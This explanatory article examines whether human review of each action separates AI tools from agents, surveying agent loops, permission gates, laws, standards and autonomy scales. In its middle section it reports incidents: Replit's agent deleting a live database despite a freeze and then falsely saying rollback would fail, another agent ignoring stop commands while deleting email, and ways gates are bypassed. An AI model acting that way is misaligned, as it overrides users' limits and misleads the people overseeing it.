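# Human review of each action as the line between AI tools and AI agents

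## What does it mean to separate tools from agents by human review?

An AI agent is, broadly, an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as running a command, sending an email or paying a bill. Beyond that, definitions differ. One common approach calls a system a tool if a person reviews each action it proposes before the action takes effect, and an agent if its actions go ahead without review. Some laws, platform rules and product designs rely on this test, though the wording varies.

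Whether a system is called a tool or an agent can have significant legal and practical consequences. In *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis of a bill that would define "agentic" AI in state law, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection note that a company's compliance obligations and liability can depend on whether a definition covers its product. The bill itself is modest. With the committee's amendments, it would add agentic systems to a state risk analysis and to a yearly inventory of what state agencies use. Osmond and Jego (2026) see larger consequences in *Mind the Gap*, where they argue that a definition based on the wrong feature assigns liability to parties who do not control the risk and shields the engineering decisions that do. The label can also determine access when a website or marketplace admits tools but excludes agents.

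### The agent loop

Most current agents have a language model at their centre, and a language model only produces text. It cannot cancel a booking. What it can do is write a request in a fixed format, giving the name of an outside program and the values to pass to it, and other software then carries the request out. Such a request is a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle:

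1. The application sends the model the user's goal and a list of the available tools.
2. The model returns one or more tool calls.
3. The application runs the calls and collects the results.
4. The application sends the results back to the model along with the conversation so far, and the model returns its next calls.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it, or hits a limit.

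In a small example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a programmer asks a model to fix some failing tests. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. Its next calls read two files. It then edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. In its last turn, it reports the fix in one sentence. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and the edit depended on what the files contained. Larger jobs can chain dozens of calls in the same way.

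An approval fits between steps 2 and 3. The model has only made a request, so the application can hold it, show it to a person and run it if the person approves. If the person refuses, the application returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Refusing a call therefore does not cancel the goal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They recommend, among other things, that products let users choose between "not this action" and "not this whole approach".

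Some tool calls run before the developer's application can hold them for review. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the work is usually finished before the application receives anything. The main technical standard for connecting models to tools doesn't require an opportunity for review either. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a human "should" always be able to deny a call, which in a technical standard is a recommendation rather than a requirement. It also leaves the form of user interaction open, so a product with no approvals at all can comply.

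### The test and what it leaves open

Under this test, a system is a tool if a person approves every action before it takes effect, and an agent if even one action takes effect without approval.

A traveller gives an AI assistant access to her inbox, calendar, airline account and payment card. Her flight is cancelled, and she asks the assistant to rebook. It makes 30 tool calls, 26 of which only read the airline's notice, her calendar, the fares and seats on other flights, and the refund rules. In the other 4, it makes changes by cancelling the old booking, paying for a new one, emailing her hotel about the later arrival and updating her calendar.

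The test demands 30 approvals if all actions count, but only 4 if it is limited to consequential actions, meaning those that change something outside the system. Products mostly follow the narrower reading. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends Manual mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for people who want to review every action themselves, but even that mode allows reads without a prompt. If "every action" is taken literally, Claude Code would therefore count as an agent even in its most closely supervised setting.

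The smaller number depends on somebody sorting the calls. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool's supplier can give it yes-or-no labels, such as "read-only" and "destructive", and an application may skip the confirmation for a tool labelled read-only. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, sorted actions for non-programmers into four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and gaining access to private information. By that list, the calls that open the traveller's inbox need approval even though they only read, so the total is between 4 and 30. A read can also bring in text that an attacker planted to steer the model. In a post on its labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside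 are together enough for data theft, and the flight assistant has all three.

The next choice is when the review must happen. "Before it takes effect" is ambiguous for actions that can still be reversed or stopped, such as a payment the airline will refund until midnight or an email that waits an hour in the outbox. Some people would also accept a check after the fact. Suppose the assistant makes the 4 changes without asking, and the traveller reviews the log that evening. She can move the calendar entry back and may get the fare refunded, but she cannot unsend the email. The assistant is an agent under the test as stated, and a tool only if later review counts.

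Whether a system counts as a tool or an agent could depend on what it can do, how it behaves by default, or how a particular person uses it. These criteria can classify the same program differently, as Claude Code shows. Its six permission modes range from allowing only reads without a prompt to allowing everything without one. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, sessions normally start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. On Enterprise plans, they start in Manual. Automated review is not review by a person, so if only consequential actions count, Claude Code is by default an agent for customers on the first three plans and a tool for Enterprise customers. It is an agent for all of them if the criterion is capability. If the criterion is use, it can change class mid-session, because some permission prompts include an option that approves the command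 and immediately switches to auto mode.

The same exercise works for the flight assistant. Suppose it comes with prompts for the 4 changes, but the traveller turned the prompts off in the settings for this trip and read the whole log in the evening.

| Basis of the label | All 30 calls count, review before | Only the 4 changes count, review before | Only the 4 changes count, later review accepted |
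|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (prompts can be off) | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Default (prompts for the 4 changes) | Agent | Tool | Tool |
| Actual use (prompts off, log read later) | Agent | Agent | Tool |

The top right cell reads "agent" because nothing requires her to open the log. The software is identical in all nine cells. Only a product that requires approval for all 30 calls, with no way to turn the prompts off, would be labeled a "tool" throughout. A rule that refers only to "human review of each action", without settling any of these points, does not determine whether the assistant is a tool or an agent.

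### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

People oversee these systems in several ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing. If each action needs approval, the work stops and waits. If the person watches and can interrupt, the work continues, and if the person checks afterwards, it has already happened. Inattention delays the work in the first case and removes protection in the other two, though protection can also be lost in the first case if the person approves without looking. Under the human-review test, only a system that needs approval for each action is a tool.

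Actual practice is more mixed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers, distinguishes four forms of oversight: limits set in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review after the fact. The first two come before the agent acts, so they shape its actions without approving any particular one. Developers also tend to monitor less once the work is under way. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) treats "Wait" as a separate stage between monitoring and reviewing, because developers do not always watch a running agent. Some supervise other agents meanwhile, and some do unrelated things. The power to stop an agent is of little use while nobody is watching it. Salerno and colleagues likewise found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of an action.

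One product can use several forms of review at once. At the product's launch in July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) said that the agent would ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase, that certain critical tasks, such as sending email, would require the user's active supervision, and that the user could interrupt at any time. In the flight example, the user would approve the payment and watch the email being sent, but would do neither for most of the reading. Whether the product is called a tool or an agent then depends on questions such as whether watching an email being sent counts as approving it.

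### An enforced gate and an instruction to ask

The discussion so far assumes that a system asks for permission when it is supposed to. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform on which users build software by describing what they want. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to SFist (2025), it had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them. The project was under a declared freeze as well. The agent still deleted the live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

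Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts. The agent's confession that it had "panicked" is generated text, so it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. His remedies were changes to the software rather than a more strongly worded instruction: automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot change the code.

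That choice makes sense given how the loop works. An instruction is part of the text the model receives, so it can make a tool call more or less likely but cannot block it. A gate is code that runs between the request and its execution, and it blocks any call that lacks approval, whatever the model has produced. Anthropic draws the same distinction for Claude Code, where the program enforces the permission rules and written instructions only shape what the model attempts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) classifies 21 proposed permission systems and uses the category "None" for enforcement that relies on the agent's best efforts to comply. Yan cites a second case, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to, so watching it was not enough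 either.

Training a model to ask for confirmation is a stronger safeguard than instructing it to, but either way the model still decides whether to ask. OpenAI described the confirmations in ChatGPT agent as trained behaviour. When Michael and Roesner tried the product in May and June 2026, they found no way to set permissions for its remote browser or to approve or deny its actions there, and it opened Gmail freely.

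The test is usable only if "a person approves every action" means that no action can run without approval. If it means only that the system normally asks first, Lemkin's system was a tool until it deleted his database, and nobody could have known beforehand whether it was a tool or an agent.

Gates can also miss actions they are meant to stop. A Claude Code rule that blocks the command "git push", which uploads code, does not catch the same command written as "git -C . push", and Anthropic warns that such rules are not a security boundary. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking because a model had judged that the request already implied consent. Mislabelled tools can cause the same problem. If the airline's cancellation tool is falsely labelled "read-only" and the flight assistant relies on the label, the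 cancellation runs without a prompt. The traveller sees 3 prompts instead of the 4 she expected, and although she approves them all, the assistant counts as an agent under the test because she did not review the cancellation.

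## How do laws and regulators define an AI agent?

The human-review test is older than language models. In US federal law it goes back to the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN) of 2000, which Congress passed so that nobody could reject a contract merely because it was electronic. Companies were already letting computers place and accept orders unattended, and the act calls such a program an "electronic agent". The official text in govinfo's *Title 15* defines this as a computer program or other automated means "used independently" to start an action or respond to electronic records "in whole or in part without review or action by an individual at the ...".

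A year earlier, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for US states to adopt, had approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. Its definition is almost identical but ends at "individual", omitting the phrase that begins "at the time". Every state except New York has adopted UETA, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's overview, *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. E-SIGN lets a state that adopts UETA apply it instead of the main federal rules in matters of state law, so the definition without "at the time" applies widely.

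### How the wording works

A program falls outside both definitions if an individual contributes "review or action". This condition is easy to meet, because clicking an approve button is an action even if the person has read nothing. On a plain reading, a traveller who approves the payment for her new flight without looking at it has still acted, so the assistant did not make that payment as an electronic agent. The human-review test is stricter because the person must also examine the action.

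The words "in whole or in part" are ambiguous. They may describe how much of the work the program does, so that a program handling one part of a sale can be an electronic agent for that part, or they may describe how much of the work goes unreviewed. The difference matters if the flight assistant asks the traveller before each of its 4 changes but not before its 26 reads. A court that looked only at the payment would find that the traveller acted at the time, and that no electronic agent made the payment. A court that looked at the whole rebooking would find that part of it went ahead without review, and on the second reading the assistant would be an electronic agent despite the 4 approvals. UETA has a comma after "in part", which favours the first reading, but E-SIGN does not. Neither act defines "action", so it is also unclear whether the action is the whole booking or each of the 30 tool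 calls.

UETA's official comments clarify only a related term, "automated transaction". In their example, a carmaker's computer sends an order, and an employee of the supplier reviews and accepts it. The whole transaction still counts as automated because nobody reviewed anything on the carmaker's side. The example doesn't cover a single party who reviews some steps and skips the rest, which is how most people use agents now.

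Under E-SIGN's closing words, neither review before the action nor review after it counts. A traveller who sets a price limit on Monday has not reviewed the ticket that a program buys on Thursday, and reading the log that evening makes no difference. UETA's comments also exclude review beforehand, since they describe an electronic agent as able to act, once activated, "without further attention of that party". They don't discuss review afterwards, but it would be odd if that counted, because people need to know when they make a contract whether it binds them.

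Both definitions classify a program by how someone uses it. A program that could run unattended but waits for a clerk each time is not "used" without review. The term "automated transaction" varies this test by covering dealings in which people do not review the records "in the ordinary course", so normal practice decides whether a dealing qualifies. If a clerk opens one order in a thousand, that order probably still falls within the definition.

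### What the label does

These acts draw no line between tools and agents. UETA's comments treat the electronic agent as a tool in order to assign responsibility. Whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results, because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". The drafters expected this view to become outdated. They wrote that artificial intelligence might one day produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

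The label's main effect is to make contracts binding. Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machines. Section 9 attributes an electronic agent's acts to the person using it, as when a company's computer sends a purchase order because stock has run low. E-SIGN is more limited. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and leaves attribution to other law.

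UETA also lets an individual escape the result of an error she makes while dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent, but only if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must notify the other side promptly, return or destroy what she received as instructed, and have had no benefit from it. The parties cannot contract out of the rule.

Suppose the traveller books on the airline's website herself and types the wrong date. If the site charges her without showing a confirmation screen, she may be able to undo the purchase. If it shows her the details and she clicks through, the rule no longer applies and she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The rule doesn't help her if her own assistant picks the wrong date, because it covers only errors that individuals make. The comments class a program's error as a "system error", which other rules govern. The one protection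 in UETA that depends on the label was written for people dealing with a program, so it does little for someone who has a program act for her.

The ambiguity in "in whole or in part" matters little here, because the traveller probably owes the same amount on either reading. She is bound by her own act if she approves the payment, and very likely bound by the assistant's act on her behalf if it pays without asking. The ambiguity would matter much more in a statute that used the same words to decide when a licence, an audit or a special liability rule applies.

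### From use to capability

UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on international trade law, later published a successor to these rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the General Assembly had recommended to governments in December 2024. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it. It defines an "automated system" as a computer system that is "capable of" acting "without the necessary review or intervention" of a human being.

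The change from "used" to "capable" matters a lot for a product with adjustable settings. The flight assistant might fall outside E-SIGN for the payment when its prompts are on. Under the model law, it is an automated system whether the prompts are on or off, as long as it can run without them. The phrase "the necessary review" is awkward, and a company could argue that a system with compulsory approvals isn't capable of acting without them. It couldn't argue this if the approvals were optional.

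No one can challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did. If the parties have not agreed on a procedure for attribution, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. A country may also adopt an optional article on unexpected actions. Under that article, the airline could not hold the traveller to the assistant's purchase of 40 seats for one passenger if she could not reasonably have expected it and the airline should have realised that. This protects the person using the system, which UETA's error rule does not do.

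### California's SB 1106

The definitions in these laws were written to deal with contracts. California's SB 1106 attempted a general definition that later laws on any subject could borrow. FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026) records that the state Senate passed the bill 39–0 on 19 May 2026, when it was about how often data brokers must process requests to delete personal information. Its author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, replaced the contents with a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence" on 11 June, so the unanimous vote is not evidence of what senators thought about AI agents.

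The June draft covered "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output involves an element of chance, if it was capable of all of the following:

- working towards multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them
- carrying out actions, such as running code, using outside tools, making purchases or entering accounts that need a login
- "egressing the network or shell", which roughly means reaching beyond the computer network or command-line environment in which the system or its user works

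In their analysis for a hearing on 1 July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out three criticisms from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill on condition of changes. The group argued that "stochastic" describes today's language models, so a system built differently could escape the definition while posing the same risks, and enforcement agencies would have to establish how stochastic a product was. It objected to the word "all" because a system that carried out tasks and used outside services on its own would fall outside the definition if it did not also leave its network. It also thought that details such as network egress and purchases were too narrow or would soon be outdated. The UN model law had already avoided the first problem by providing that an automated system may be deterministic or non-deterministic.

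The group's own replacement dropped "stochastic" and made the criteria alternatives, but it applied only to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents". A single assistant rebooking a flight would not count, however freely it acted. The replacement also used the term "AI agents" to define agentic AI without defining that term.

Committee staff wrote that the June definition was "neither simple nor broad", and argued that it should be both. Companies, agencies and courts should be able to tell whether a law covers a product without an expert on system design. The definition should be broad because other laws copy umbrella terms. For example, California's definition of "artificial intelligence" took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes eighteen months later. A legislature can narrow a broad term for one statute, by adding a phrase such as "covered AI system",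 more easily than it can widen a narrow term that many statutes already use. Staff also wanted a definition to describe what a system does, because how it works will change.

They drafted an example definition, drawing on an OECD study of how researchers use the terms. It would cover systems of "one or more agents" that can break down tasks, adapt, and "select, direct, or execute actions", whether "autonomously or semi-autonomously". Requiring human approval for each action would not exclude a system. An assistant that selects a flight and then waits for permission to buy it has selected an action, and "semi-autonomously" seems to have been written for such cases. The definition again leaves "agents" undefined, though "one or more" allows for a system with a single agent.

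The committee adopted a different text, which the author had supplied. SB 1106 as amended on 2 July 2026 describes an AI system with these features:

1. It can pursue multistep or abstract goals.
2. It does this by independently breaking the goals into tasks or delegating them.
3. It adjusts its own behaviour to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent".
4. It can act in the world, for example by running code, using outside tools, buying things, entering accounts that need a login, or "operating outside its own".

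The fourth item really does end there. A noun is missing, perhaps "environment" or "network", and the same gap appears in the committee's analysis.

This text resolved the first criticism by dropping "stochastic", and most of the third by making the listed actions examples. It only partly resolved the second, since a system must still have all four features. It also moved closer to the human-review test, because acting on outcomes instead of consent changed from something an agentic system's behaviour "may include" in June to a requirement in July.

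### The July text and the flight assistant

The committee's analysis uses a New York Times description of travel bots as an easy case. The traveller sets dates and a price range and provides her card details, and the bot watches prices and books for her. She doesn't approve the booking when it is made, and the July text plainly covers the bot. The flight assistant is a better test because it can ask for approval before it books.

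Suppose approval prompts are on for all 4 changes. The assistant looks for seats on the next flight, finds none, and searches a later one without asking. It has independently broken the job into tasks and adjusted to a result. It can also buy a ticket, although it needs permission each time. The assistant is agentic under the July text even with these approvals, because they control the purchase and not the planning.

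Now suppose the traveller is prompted to approve each of the 30 calls before it runs. The model still chooses each call based on the last result, and does so before she sees the call, so it arguably adjusts its behaviour before waiting for her consent. A company could reply that the model's "behaviour" is only what runs, and that nothing runs without her consent. That argument is reasonable, and on that reading the third feature would be missing.

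The argument fails for most products because the July text uses the word "can", which makes the test what a system is able to do. The phrase about consent describes one of the ways the system can pursue its goals. If the traveller can switch the prompts off in a menu, the assistant can proceed without waiting, whatever the current setting. On this reading, Claude Code would be agentic in every permission mode. Only a product with compulsory approval for every call could still rely on the company's argument. Few products work this way, and few people would want to approve each call when some only read a calendar.

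The bill also excluded a system that responds only to the user's direct prompts and instructions "and lacks network egress or shell access". A system must meet both conditions to be excluded, and the flight assistant fails the second as soon as it contacts the airline. The second condition is also ambiguous. It would normally mean having neither network egress nor shell access, but a company whose product had only one of them would surely argue that lacking the other was enough.

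The exclusion would have had very little effect, because the main definition already leaves out systems that only respond to direct prompts. Such systems do not break goals into tasks independently. The exclusion does not mention approval either, although it was the obvious place to do so if the author had meant to exempt systems whose users review every action.

SB 1106 never became law. On 5 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, a holding list for bills whose cost exceeds a set threshold. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists it as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026), a summary by RCRC, an association of rural Californian counties, describes bills held that day as "effectively dead" for the 2025–26 session. The deadline for the full legislature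 to pass bills was 31 August, and in early November the CalMatters record of SB 1106 still showed nothing after the August hearing. No opponent had registered against the bill when the privacy committee heard it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had written that it would be the first state or federal law to define agentic AI, so by the group's account no such law existed when the bill died.

### Europe and Singapore

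The European Union, by contrast, does not define AI agents. The European Commission states in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the EU's main AI law, that AI agents "are not a separate category of AI". It argues that the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. An agent typically contains such a model and usually has some form of interface, which makes it a system.

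The Commission is cautious because people use "AI agent" loosely for different kinds of things and the boundary with other AI is still moving. It sees broad agreement only that an agent must be able to take in information from its environment and carry out actions that may affect that environment. The flight assistant does both whether its prompts are on or off, and it is an AI system either way. Human review does not affect whether the Act covers the assistant, though it can affect which duties apply, which depends largely on what a system is for.

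Elsewhere, the Act considers autonomy as a matter of degree. A model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive when the Commission determines whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a classification that places extra obligations on its provider. These criteria apply to the model, which may be used in thousands of products, some with human approval of actions and some without. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary", so a separate category for them could still be added.

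Singapore has guidance specifically for AI agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The minister for digital development announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports a revision on 20 May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* describes the framework as covering agents that can independently plan, reason and act to achieve objectives on behalf of users. It applies to any organisation that deploys such agents in Singapore, whether it built or bought them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

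In this framework, human approval is a safeguard for agents, so an assistant that asks before paying still counts as an agent. The IMDA, the government agency that wrote the framework, recommends "significant checkpoints" at which a person must approve, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of whether the oversight still works, because it is worried about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

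That arrangement seems better for a regulator who doubts the quality of approvals. If adding a checkpoint turned an agent into a tool, the framework would no longer cover it, and the advice to audit the checkpoint would no longer apply to the systems that need it. A definition that exempts reviewed systems does give companies a reason to build in review. But a legislature can create the same incentive by keeping those systems in the definition and exempting them from particular duties, much as the California committee's staff suggested for broad terms in general.

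### The definitions compared

The flight assistant prompts the traveller about its 4 changes, but the traveller can switch the prompts off. Every text below covers the assistant except the two American contract statutes, under which coverage depends on how a court divides up the booking. Those two statutes come closest to the human-review test, but the result matters least under them.

| Source | Legal force | Key wording | Is human review part of the definition? | Capability or use? |
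|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SIGN, 2000 | US federal statute | "without review or action by an individual", at the time | Yes, but any action by a person is enough | Use |
| UETA, 1999 | Model statute, adopted by 49 states and the District of Columbia | "without review or action by an individual" | Yes, with no time stated | Use |
| UNCITRAL model law, 2024 | None until a country enacts it | "capable of carrying out actions without the necessary review or intervention" | Yes | Capability |
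| SB 1106, June 2026 draft | None; replaced in July | "based on outcomes rather than instructions or consent" | Only as an optional feature | Capability |
| SB 1106, July 2026 text | None; died in committee | "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent" | Yes, as one of several features | Capability |
| Committee staff's example, July 2026 | None; never part of the bill | "autonomously or semi-autonomously" | No | Capability |
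| European Commission on the AI Act | Preliminary guidance on a binding law | "not a separate category of AI" | No | Capability; many duties then depend on intended use |
| Singapore's framework, 2026, as summarised by Conventus Law | Voluntary guidance | "independently plan, reason, and take autonomous actions" | No; approval is a recommended safeguard | Capability |

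## How do standards bodies and researchers define an AI agent?

Standards bodies and researchers mostly define an AI agent as a system that pursues a goal and acts on its surroundings, without mentioning human review. They treat its independence from people as a matter of degree, so an assistant that waits for approval before each action is usually still an agent, but one with little autonomy.

### The OECD's two terms

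In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper that compares existing definitions. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI, though people often use the terms interchangeably. It describes AI agents as systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt as inputs and circumstances change. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives autonomously over long periods, with "minimal human supervision".

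Neither definition has a cut-off. "A degree of autonomy" could be a small one, and minimal supervision is still some supervision. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the paper, reports a scale with four levels of "action autonomy":

- none: the system makes recommendations, and only the person decides whether to act
- low: the system suggests an action and proceeds only if a person approves
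- medium: the system acts unless a person steps in to stop it
- high: the system acts without any human involvement

The human-review test draws its line between low and medium autonomy on the OECD's scale, which treats a system that needs approval for everything as already having some autonomy. At the two lowest levels, a person makes the decision, but the levels differ in who carries it out. A traveller using a fare-comparison site buys the ticket herself, while the flight assistant buys it for her once she approves.

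This way of grading machines dates to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation. At level 1 a person does the whole job, and at level 10 the computer decides whether to do it and whether to tell anyone. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. The OECD's low and medium levels are close to levels 5 and 6, and the better-known levels of driving automation follow the same general idea.

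### A thermostat, a chatbot and a coding assistant

Three simple cases show how far the definitions differ. The first is a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room falls below 19 degrees. The second is a chatbot that only answers questions in text. The third is a coding assistant that needs its user's approval for each tool call, even to read a file, which is a stricter rule than Claude Code's Manual mode applies.

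The international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines an AI agent as an "automated" entity that senses its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of its goals. "Automated" means that the system functions without human intervention "under specified conditions". A thermostat fits this definition well if a set temperature counts as a goal. A chatbot arguably fits too, because a note in the standard allows actions to be "physical or cognitive" and gives translations as an example.

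The coding assistant, which can rewrite a company's software, is harder to classify under the ISO/IEC definition than a thermostat. If the user can switch the approvals off, the assistant can run without intervention under some conditions, so it is an agent. If the approvals are compulsory, it can never complete a tool call alone. A company could then argue that it is not automated, although the model still produces each request without help.

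The standard also defines "autonomy" unusually strictly, as a system's ability to change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control or oversight. A system that operates under such oversight is "heteronomous". Most products on sale are heteronomous, including Claude Code in most of its modes. They can still be agents, because the definition of an agent uses the word "automated", not "autonomous". But a law that regulated "autonomous agents" using the ISO/IEC meaning of "autonomous" would cover very few systems.

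In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that agents consist of "at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software". Scaffolding is the code around the model that gives it tools. NIST's current definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from October that it wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. *Key Practices* defines "SI agents" as systems that can interact with their surroundings, take in information and "autonomously execute actions" towards a set goal. SI is short for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI. The guidance still describes agents as a model and scaffolding, but adds the word "typically".

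The thermostat is not an agent under this wording because it is not an AI system. The chatbot probably isn't one either, because the January notice did not seek comments on chatbots "not orchestrated to act autonomously" and covered only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves.

For the coding assistant, the word "can" makes optional approvals irrelevant, as it did in SB 1106. The effect of compulsory approvals is less clear, because a system that always has to wait for approval cannot execute anything autonomously in the ordinary sense. Still, NIST listed "approvals for consequential actions" among the controls that people might place on agents, which suggests that a system with such controls is still an agent. The October guidance also suggests that an agent can operate under oversight, because it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant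 uninstructed actions that compromise, for example, measures its operator imposed to ensure human oversight.

| Definition | Thermostat | Text-only chatbot | Coding assistant with approval before every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI agent" | No; a fixed rule is hardly an AI system | Probably not; it acts on nothing outside the conversation | Yes, with low autonomy |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | No | No | Only if it coordinates several agents and its design allows for minimal supervision |
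| ISO/IEC, 2022 | Yes, on the wording | Arguably | Yes if approvals are optional; doubtful if compulsory |
| NIST, October 2026 | No | Probably not | Yes if approvals are optional; unclear if compulsory |

According to PPC Land, the OECD paper uses thermostats, which operate independently but cannot reason about goals, to distinguish autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, while agency includes forming goals and planning for the long term.

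### Five levels, named for the user's role

The most detailed scale for current AI agents comes from three researchers at the University of Washington. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent broadly, as software that includes one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. Its autonomy is the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. To illustrate the levels, they keep the model, the tools and the computer the same and give the agent one request throughout, to help the user understand generative AI's effect on the US economy. Only the user's role changes:

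1. *Operator.* The user plans the work, and the agent acts only when she invokes it or approves its suggestion. It proposes search terms when she opens a search engine, and code completions when she opens an editor.
2. *Collaborator.* The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. She might keep the data analysis and hand over the reading. She can take over the agent's work at any point.
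3. *Consultant.* The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise, such as which areas of the literature to explore further. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over directly.
4. *Approver.* The agent displays its plan without asking for feedback. It involves the user only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or reaches a consequential action. She can specify in advance which actions need her approval.
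5. *Observer.* The agent does everything, including working around obstacles. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but she cannot otherwise influence it.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have high autonomy on simple, well-defined tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define roughly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator but processes large volumes of sums without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. On this view, human review of every action lowers an agent's autonomy, but the system is still an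 agent.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes building fully autonomous agents, especially those that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits. It says "semi-autonomous" systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on how much autonomy they have, how complex their tasks are and what the people involved do.

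The user of a level 4 agent is called an "approver" but approves only selected actions. The flight assistant that asks before its 4 changes, but not before its 26 reads, is therefore roughly a level 4 agent, one step below full autonomy. Under the human-review test, the same assistant is a tool if only consequential actions count. Feng and colleagues don't think approval always makes much difference to risk. They write that a level 4 agent that can generate its own revenue once a user clicks "approve" has similar risks to a level 5 agent that needs no click.

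An assistant that asks for approval before all 30 calls is harder to place on the scale. Approval before actions is a level 1 control, but at level 1 the user also does the planning. This assistant decides which flights to check and what to do when one is full, as it might at level 3 or 4. The scale combines who plans and who approves into one number, but an agent can do all the planning while the user approves every action.

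Levels also describe a design, which a product may not follow. Based on public releases and demos as of June 2025, Feng and colleagues gave Replit's agent as an example of level 3, where an agent should still seek approval for consequential actions. A month later, Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" for such problems. A developer would submit an agent with evidence that it stays at or below a given level, and an independent body would test it before issuing the certificate. Adding a new tool, such as one that can modify a database, could invalidate the certificate.

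The framework's proposed measure of autonomy is less convincing. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, they would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passed. The help it needed would determine its level. But an agent that never asks for permission and is bad at the work would need a lot of help, so it would receive a low autonomy level. The test partly measures capability, which the rest of the framework separates from autonomy. For the human-review question, it would be more useful to check which actions the software can carry out when nobody responds.

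### The criteria that recur

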